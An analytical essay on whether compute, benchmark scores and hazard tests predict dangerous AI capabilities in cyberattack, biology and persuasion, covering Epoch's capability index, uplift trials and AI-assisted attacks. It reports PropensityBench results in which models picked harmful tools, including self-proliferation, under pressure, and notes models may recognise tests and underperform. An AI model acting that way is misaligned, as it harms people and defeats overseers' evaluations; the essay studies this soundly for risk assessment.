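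Ord distinguished this from inference used during the developer's own training, for example to generate reasoning that the model then learns from. That compute can count toward the training total if the rules include it, and its effect on governance is less clear. A version of the argument goes back to OpenAI's first reasoning models. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from late 2024, judged that o1-preview and o1-mini would probably both have been too small to fall under SB 1047, a vetoed California bill aimed at the next generation of leading models.

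The usual reply is that inference is expensive. All of a model's users share the cost of training, but each user pays for inference every time. Few people can therefore use an ability that needs a huge budget, and they can use it less often. Ord accepted much of this. He thought high running costs would make open models less important, since many people who could download one could not afford to run it well. He also thought these costs would reduce the impact of the first human-level systems, because few copies could run at once.

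How much protection this gives depends on the cost per success rather than the cost per attempt. Irregular proposed calculating the cost per success as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's March tests, an average run cost about $10 at the 50-million-token limit. If 2% of such runs succeeded, each success would cost about $500, which almost any criminal could afford.

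Zero Energy was even cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, at a median cost of $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run cost about $50. At these prices, cost hardly limits who can attack a small network, and getting access to a model without its safeguards is a bigger obstacle.

The reply holds up better for longer operations. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow nearly in proportion to the time a human expert would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. At GPT-6.2 Astra's average price on Zero Energy, about $2.30 per million tokens, each billion tokens would cost $2,300. Hundreds of week-long attacks could therefore be very expensive, although a state or a large criminal group could pay. *Tipping the Scales* (Center for New American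 Security, 2025) even lists growing inference costs among the developments that may favour attackers, who need to succeed only once while defenders have to protect everything.

Inference costs are also falling quickly. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $429, more than 2.5 times the median for its successor. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that successful runs with Astra were substantially cheaper than with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. High inference costs may at first limit a new ability to a few users, but this evidence suggests they won't for long.

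## Do general benchmark scores predict dangerous capabilities?

General benchmarks test the finished model, so their scores reflect better methods, post-training and the choice of training data, which training compute does not measure. Most notable models have published scores on general benchmarks, but few have results on the same hazard test. If dangerous capabilities rise with general ability, regulators could use general benchmark scores to estimate the missing hazard test results.

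### From many tests to one general factor

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Epoch AI cautions that some of this agreement is an effect of time, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

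When tests agree this much, researchers can replace a whole table of scores with one number per model. The usual method is principal component analysis. The researcher arranges the scores with a row for each model and a column for each test, then typically rescales every column to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The next step is to find the weights, one per test, that make the weighted totals differ as much as possible from model to model. The general score of model i is then

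Gᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + wₖzᵢₖ

Here zᵢ₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first test, w₁ is that test's weight and k is the number of tests. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always produce larger differences.

With only two tests, each model is a point on a graph. If the tests are correlated, the points form a long, narrow cloud, and the method finds the cloud's long axis. A model's general score is its position along that axis. If every pair of k tests has the same positive correlation r, the long axis accounts for r + (1 − r)/k of the total variation. At a correlation of 0.73, that share is about 87% for two tests and falls towards 73% as more tests are added.

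Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variation. The largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond and 0.29 for a coding test to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Many models were missing scores on many of the tests, so Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, which probably made the tests look a little more alike than they are.

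### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Missing scores are a bigger problem over longer periods, because old models have no scores on today's hard tests and new models are rarely run on the old, easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by estimating both each test's difficulty and each model's ability. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), likens the approach to item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

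Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates models with capabilities near D. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does.

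| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at a capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at a capability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on one scale if another model links them. For example, an old model and a middling one might both have scores on an easy benchmark, while the middling one and a new model both have scores on a hard one. The middling model's scores then connect the two benchmarks, so the old and new models can be compared. The calculation doesn't use size, compute or release date. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

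The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on such an index despite being very capable in its own field. A model tuned mainly for breaking into computers could therefore be dangerous despite an unremarkable score.

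### Do dangerous capabilities follow the general factor?

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on benchmarks from across the field of safety testing with general capability in dozens of models. It found that scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and training compute. The paper mainly warned that developers could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

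The sign of the correlation between general benchmark scores and safety benchmark scores matters as much as its size for predicting danger. A positive correlation means that more capable models look safer on a test where a high score indicates safe behavior, but more dangerous on WMDP, where a high score indicates more hazardous knowledge. Safety benchmarks include both kinds of test, so a finding about them as a group cannot establish whether a general score predicts a particular hazard.

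Cyberattack capability is a fairly clean test of whether general scores predict dangerous capabilities, because the ECI includes almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI, built by adding 34 cyber benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on both indexes in October 2026, scoring 169 on the general index and 171 on the cyber index. General scores would therefore have correctly predicted how these two models ranked on the cyber index.

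The closeness of 169 and 171 is much less meaningful than it looks, because Epoch AI scales the cyber index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 get the same scores on both indexes. This forces the two indexes to rise at about the same overall pace, so the Cyber ECI cannot show whether hacking skill is improving faster than general ability. It can still show a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. A forecast that assumed steady progress would have underestimated the model's cyber score.

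In biology, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are a clear counterexample, because they matched the unfiltered model on general benchmarks but not on hazardous biology. The general factor also depends heavily on reasoning, mathematics and coding, so I expect general scores to predict exploit-writing better than knowledge of rare pathogens.

Persuasion fits worst of all, at least in one comparison. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the ECI, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the more persuasive of the two in the British conversation experiment. (The index score may belong to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which would narrow the difference.)

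### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI removed the first component from its benchmark data, then found the direction in which models still differed most. This second component, which Epoch AI nicknamed "Claudiness", gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while GPT-5, o4-mini and several versions of GPT-4o scored lowest.

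The component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with components from random data, so it may be partly noise. If it is real, two models with equal general scores could still differ in the skills an attacker needs, because cyberattacks require the same kind of long agentic work as the tests with positive weights.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why the first component dominates. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or many separate abilities may rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Both would produce much the same benchmark data, but with a single ability, a rising general score would be evidence of dangerous capabilities that nobody had trained for or tested. If the abilities are separate, a dangerous capability would rise with the general score only while developers trained for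 related skills, and a company could raise one without the other.

Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence that abilities are separate, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The filtered biology models similarly suggest that factual knowledge is separate from other abilities.

The evidence for cyberattack is mixed. The Chinese company Z.ai said the hacking skills of its model GLM-5.3 emerged during post-training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That sounds like a by-product of general improvement. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories are deliberately fine-tuning open models for cyber tasks. Outsiders can't separate the effects of general improvement and deliberate fine-tuning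 without knowing what the training included.

### Are open models further behind in hacking than in general ability?

Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, so defenders have until open models match the best closed ones to prepare. If general benchmark scores were a good guide to hacking ability, open models should lag by about the same amount of time on general benchmarks as on hacking tests.

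Open models appear to trail closed models by longer on the Cyber ECI than on a general index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to find the first publicly available closed model to reach each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. On the Cyber ECI, the best open model in October was GLM-5.3, with 160. Mantell and Stewart put the gap there at six to seven months, because that score fell between those of GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April).

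Epoch AI found in May that open models had trailed by four months on the general ECI since January. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of four to seven months on cyber, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

| Estimate | Ability | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January | 4 months |
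| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

These figures measure the gap at different times. AISI measured it when the open models were released, while the October and December figures measure it up to the day of measurement, so they grow until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its parameters on 4 November. GLM-5.3 was already in the news in mid-August, when it would have been four or five months behind on the Cyber ECI. The cyber gap is still about twice as long as the general gap when measured this way, but both are shorter than the headline figures.

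The October and December estimates also concern different models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters were not yet public in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) allows both lags to be compared for the same model. Kimi performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 148 days before Kimi's parameters became public. Kimi was therefore about five months behind on hacking, compared with about two months on general scores. I find this comparison the most convincing, though it rests on only three networks and a match with one closed model.

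It is unclear whether open models lag unusually far behind in hacking. They seem to do worse on any test that their developers have not seen, so general scores may overstate their abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The Cyber ECI has drawn on internal tests from AISI and OpenAI, among others, so part of the wider cyber gap could exist just because those tests are private. Epoch AI also found a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, which has nothing to do with cyberattack.

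Epoch AI's four-month gap between open and closed models in May corresponded to eight ECI points, but at 14 points a year the frontier would take about seven months to gain that many. Both figures can be right because the gap in months depends on when a closed model first reached the open model's score. A sudden leap by the newest closed model doesn't change that date, but it immediately widens the gap in points.

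A gap also measures only relative ability. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind in October, yet Bogaart and colleagues reported that in a controlled test it turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users.

### General ability and willingness to cause harm

Propensity, the readiness to use a harmful ability, seems to have even less to do with general scores. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) is designed to measure it separately from capability. Models act as agents in simulated jobs, where they get a task and two tools, one safe and one harmful. They are told that either tool would achieve the goal and are explicitly warned about the consequences of using the harmful one. Because both tools are easy to use, the choice should reflect willingness rather than skill.

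Every correct attempt to use the safe tool then returned an error indicating a system fault, while messages put the model under growing pressure, such as a shortage of time, money or other resources. The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model copying or modifying itself without human control). Each scenario is run with six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks. The score reflects how often a model chose the harmful tool.

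Sehwag and colleagues concluded that general capability was "largely decoupled" from this propensity. Of the leading models they singled out, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest propensity and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, choosing harm at a rate of 79% under pressure. Yet their scores on the general ECI are similar, with o3 at 147 and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 145, and their margins of error overlap.

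Tool names also had a large effect. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names but kept the descriptions and warnings the same, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. In one case, they replaced a name that referred to forcing higher access rights with one about "enabling" direct access to a log. A model that reacts mainly to alarming names has not learned to avoid harm itself.

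The result does not rule out a link between benchmark scores and dangerous capabilities among one company's models, like the one Anthropic found in its internal audit of four models with shared post-training. Post-training differs much more between OpenAI and Google, and those differences could easily hide a similar trend.

*PropensityBench* has limits as a measure of danger. The tools are simulated and a language model helped generate the scenarios, so some models may have recognised that nothing real was at stake. A model that gives up after a few errors looks as careful as one that refuses on principle. Because the design treats the model as the source of the threat, it does not measure how readily the model would comply when a person asks for an attack. It also has no tasks on political persuasion.

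### How publicised scores lose their meaning

Even a benchmark that once tracked ability well can stop doing so after it becomes famous. The simplest cause is contamination, when the test questions or close copies of them get into the training data. If a model has memorised a share s of the answers and would otherwise score p, its score becomes

s + (1 − s)p

A model that would otherwise score 50% on a benchmark scores 60% if it has memorised a fifth of the answers. The resulting error in a capability index depends on the benchmark's slope, or how steeply scores rise with capability. Under the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) formula, a rise from 50% to 60% implies about two extra points of capability on ARC-AGI but five on WeirdML. Five points is roughly four months of progress at the frontier. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of one inflated score, but doesn't correct for developers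 training for all of them. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the true gap between open and closed models is wider than the ECI suggests.

Testers can check for contamination by using newer material. Epoch AI had models play the video game *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly ten years old and widely discussed online, and GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty. The researchers then tried the sequel, released in 2026. Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% at the original's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but Mantell and Stewart reasonably infer that the model was not relying only on what it had read about the older game.

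Selective reporting can raise published scores even without contamination. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model on the same 200 questions, and each version has a true score of 50%. Their results will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The best of the ten will on average score about 55%, so a company that publishes only that result overstates its model's score by about five points. A developer can also run many benchmarks and publicise the ones where its model does well. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards that publish results whether or not they are favourable.

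Benchmarks also saturate, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. Near the maximum, a small gain in score can hide a large gain in capability. Under the ECI formula, going from 50% to 55% on ARC-AGI takes about one point of capability, while going from 94% to 99% takes almost nine, or more than seven months of progress at the frontier. In practice, the highest achievable score is often below 100% because some questions contain mistakes that no level of ability could overcome.

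Hazard tests saturate in the same way. On CyberGym, which asks a model to write code that triggers a known software flaw, the open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Epoch AI had already judged in June that CyberGym was essentially saturated, partly because some of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. The gap was much larger on two tests of building attacks. On ExploitBench, which requires more fully developed attacks than CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour run on ExploitGym, eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

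The same problem affected early judgments of Mythos Preview. Some commentators thought it was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI traced this partly to tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Some of the results also came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as capable as GPT-5.5. The difference became clear only when researchers released harder tests.

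## Do tests of hazardous skills predict harm in the world?

A hard enough test can show which of two models is better at breaking into software or answering questions about viruses, but not how much harm either would cause. Harm also requires someone to get the model's help, understand it, carry out the work and succeed against a real target.

Researchers have several kinds of evidence, some closer to actual harm than others. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP measure only what a model knows. Troubleshooting questions test whether it can apply that knowledge, and simulated tasks test whether it can finish a piece of work. Trials with people measure whether anyone does better with the model's help, and records of actual misuse come closest to harm. Evidence is scarcer the closer it is to harm, and trials with people take so long that newer models have usually replaced the ones tested.

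### Troubleshooting in virology

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that expert virologists averaged 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The best model in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts, even in their own specialities.

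The strict marking exaggerates the gap. Suppose someone judges each of a question's six statements correctly with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is then q⁶, so a score of 22% corresponds to a q of about 0.78, and 44% to about 0.87. On this assumption, the model judged individual statements only moderately better than the experts, although its score was twice theirs. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't ask a colleague or run another test, as a virologist with a failed experiment normally would.

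Published scores may not all cover the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* excludes 172 of the 279 questions because they require images, and uses the remaining 107. Experts averaged 21.1% on those 107.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) gives models tools and tests whether they can complete tasks that need both biology and programming, such as designing DNA fragments. Leading models matched or exceeded human experts. The researchers also had OpenAI's o4-mini write and run a protocol on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. This is rare evidence that success in a simulation can carry over to physical work, but the robot did the handling that a novice would have to do by hand.

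### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models help people who have little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, each working either with or without models throughout. Everyone could search the internet, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added halfway through.

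| Test | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

With models, the novices also outscored the experts on the first two tests. Overall, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues reported that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), rather than the accuracy, p.

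Long-Form Virology was the one test on which models did not help. Participants in both groups received the main scientific paper on the problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect this explains the result, which would mean that much of the models' help on the other tests came from finding the right information. But the explanation is uncertain, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

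Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, experts 33% and novices with models 25%. A model's own score would have overstated what these novices could do with its help. But on Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%.

The written results are based on only ten people, and a few participants found some of the questions online. Safeguards do not seem to have made much difference, since 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

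### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial so far of whether such help from language models carries over to physical laboratory work. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are programs that block hazardous requests. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

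The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy in place of a dangerous one. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from assessed the results. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

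| Outcome | Internet only | With language models | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

The P-value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large for the model group if models made no difference. Only the last row is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and it excludes 25 people who missed too many sessions.

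Nine people completed the core tasks, five without models and four with them. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a fourfold reduction in success to more than a doubling. The trial was much too small because Hong and colleagues had planned for higher success rates, of about 19% and 40%. If models had raised success from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

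Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Participants with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Still, the result is evidence against a very large effect for novices using the models of mid-2025.

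### Why high scores did not carry over

The larger effect in the computer-based trial probably had more to do with the kind of work than with the models. Both trials used models of almost the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the laboratory group even gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final weeks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work.

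Experts write most test questions in precise technical terms, but a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In the laboratory, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Participants with access to models submitted their first material requests sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right materials.

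Some skills are also hard to convey in text and easier to learn from a demonstration, such as keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models could analyse photographs, but 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded one. Participants who used models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

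In a companion survey, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted novice success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. They overestimated how well novices would do, with or without models, and how much models would help.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. More experienced users might get more out of the same models, and newer systems make fewer errors with DNA sequences. Participants received a laboratory and materials and did not have to link the tasks into one continuous process, so the trial left out much of what a real project would require. No trial of this size has tested the models of late 2026.

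The gap between test results and real-world harm is much smaller in persuasion research, because the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues directly measured changes in people's opinions, though not in how they voted.

### Cyberattack exercises and simulated networks

Cyberattack tests resemble real misuse more closely than biology tests do, because a simulated network can run the same software as a company's, and a model can attack either one without needing a person to do physical work.

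According to AISI, models progressed on short exercises from tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year of experience in 2023 to tasks that usually need ten or more years of experience in 2025. AISI also uses a finer scale, time horizons, based on how long a human expert would need for a task. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. At the smaller token budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 16 minutes.

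In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. It later estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. METR's results for software engineering imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, so AISI could no longer tell how long a task would have to be before the model became unreliable. Expert time is also an inexact measure of how hard a task is for a model, since models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and have no trouble with others that people find hard.

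Simulated networks, called ranges, test whether a model can link many steps of an attack together. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on AISI's two ranges, The Last Ones (a 32-step attack) and Cooling Tower (a seven-step attack on an industrial control system). In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both, finishing Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. But the attacker in these ranges starts with access to the network, and nobody tries to stop the attack.

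Zero Energy, the harder range that both Astra models solved, is more realistic in some ways. It has separate corporate, management and research domains, and software that automatically protects individual machines. The models received only a goal, and devised experiments and built their own tools to reach it.

It is unclear whether a real company would be easier or harder to attack. According to Zorz, AISI had switched off one of Windows's security features, the systems lacked recent patches and there was no security team, all of which helped the models. But the network was small and new, with no real users to make mistakes and none of the forgotten, outdated systems that often give attackers a way in. Most organisations also rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy did not include. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

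### From tests to real attacks

The skills that ranges test carry over to real systems. AISI describes a model that found a way for an ordinary user of a computing system to reach other users' work and data. The attack linked five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, most of them by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, by the journalist Alexander Martin (2026), mentioned these cases in September.

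Defenders can also use models to find flaws, so more discoveries do not necessarily mean more attacks. Software makers had already been releasing patches at record rates for months. In early November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

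Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which described a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software designed for authorised security testing that lets a model run a series of hacking tools by itself. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

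The AI attack frameworks exploited no new weaknesses and gave a typical attacker no ability that was previously out of reach. The NCSC nevertheless described an "uplift in capability", because the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks the NCSC recorded disrupted services, while others gave intruders a foothold for later use.

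This evidence supports using hazard tests as an early warning, but not to identify which model will do the most damage. Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones in April, and AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. An increase in attacks that began in September roughly fits that delay. The timing may be a coincidence, though, since attacks on familiar weaknesses may need much less skill than The Last Ones does. The attackers also chose models for price and availability, which no hazard test measures. A mediocre model that thousands of criminals can run without safeguards may cause more harm than a much more capable one behind strict controls.

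Records of misuse also have gaps. The NCSC reported a marked rise but, in the account Martin quoted, gave no count of attacks. Current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so quieter attacks may be missing from the record. Anthropic has found evidence that AI helps low-skilled attackers work at the level of much more capable ones, but it can see only the misuse of its own models. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that the most sophisticated attackers may use other models to avoid being watched.

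### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so, at least under those conditions. A model that fails may simply have had too few chances. If attempts are independent, a model with the following success rate would still fail n times in a row 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten failures, that rate is 26%. After a hundred, it is still 3%, which could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

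A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office-computing part of the network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower a month later, so a test result can become outdated even while the model's name stays the same.

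Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. AISI's time estimates come from a basic scaffold and a deliberately small token budget, which keep the scores comparable but make models look weaker than they are. In biology, the novices who scored below the models they were using show how easily people can fail to draw out an ability a model has.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently or underperform. Jared Kaplan acknowledged this possibility in December 2026 when he described Anthropic's audit of its own models.

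Low scores are more informative on knowledge tests such as WMDP, because extra attempts do not give a model facts it lacks unless it can look them up.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

Anthropic had to decide how to act on this kind of evidence when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safety policy requires stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards include systems that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model's parameters.

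Trials of the Claude 4 models gave more cause for concern than earlier ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares published trials, lists a 2024 Anthropic study in which Claude 3 gave 30 experts no significant uplift. In a later trial on acquiring biological weapons, participants with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as those without a model, and participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high. Zhang and colleagues note that this uplift contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its previous, less strict standard.

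Anthropic activated the safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the danger threshold. It said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The comparison of published trials gives the two ratios without a statistical test, and Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. In groups that small, a few unusually able people can change a ratio considerably.

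It was also uncertain whether better performance in such a trial would lead to success in a laboratory. Anthropic's own laboratory trial, with eight people, found no evidence of uplift. Active Site's trial, which began the month after Opus 4's release and included that model, found no significant increase in completed work. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the 6.6% success rate that novices without a model had on the core tasks, so its result does not show that the precaution was unnecessary.

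## Can a dangerous capability be forecast before a model is trained?

Anthropic could test Claude Opus 4 only once the model existed, and by then it could already be stolen. A reliable forecast before training would let a developer tighten security, change the training data or cancel the run.

Developers can forecast a model's loss fairly well before training it. They train several small models, fit an equation like Hoffmann and colleagues' to the results, and enter the planned model's size and number of training tokens. Developers would find it harder to forecast whether the model could write a working exploit. Loss is an average over a large body of text, so the same fall in loss may leave success at one task unchanged and double it at another.

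### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As scale increases, scores on tests of such an ability stay near chance and then rise steeply. The researchers concluded that nobody could predict emergent abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. If dangerous capabilities emerge this way, developers could not tell from testing small models that larger ones will have them.

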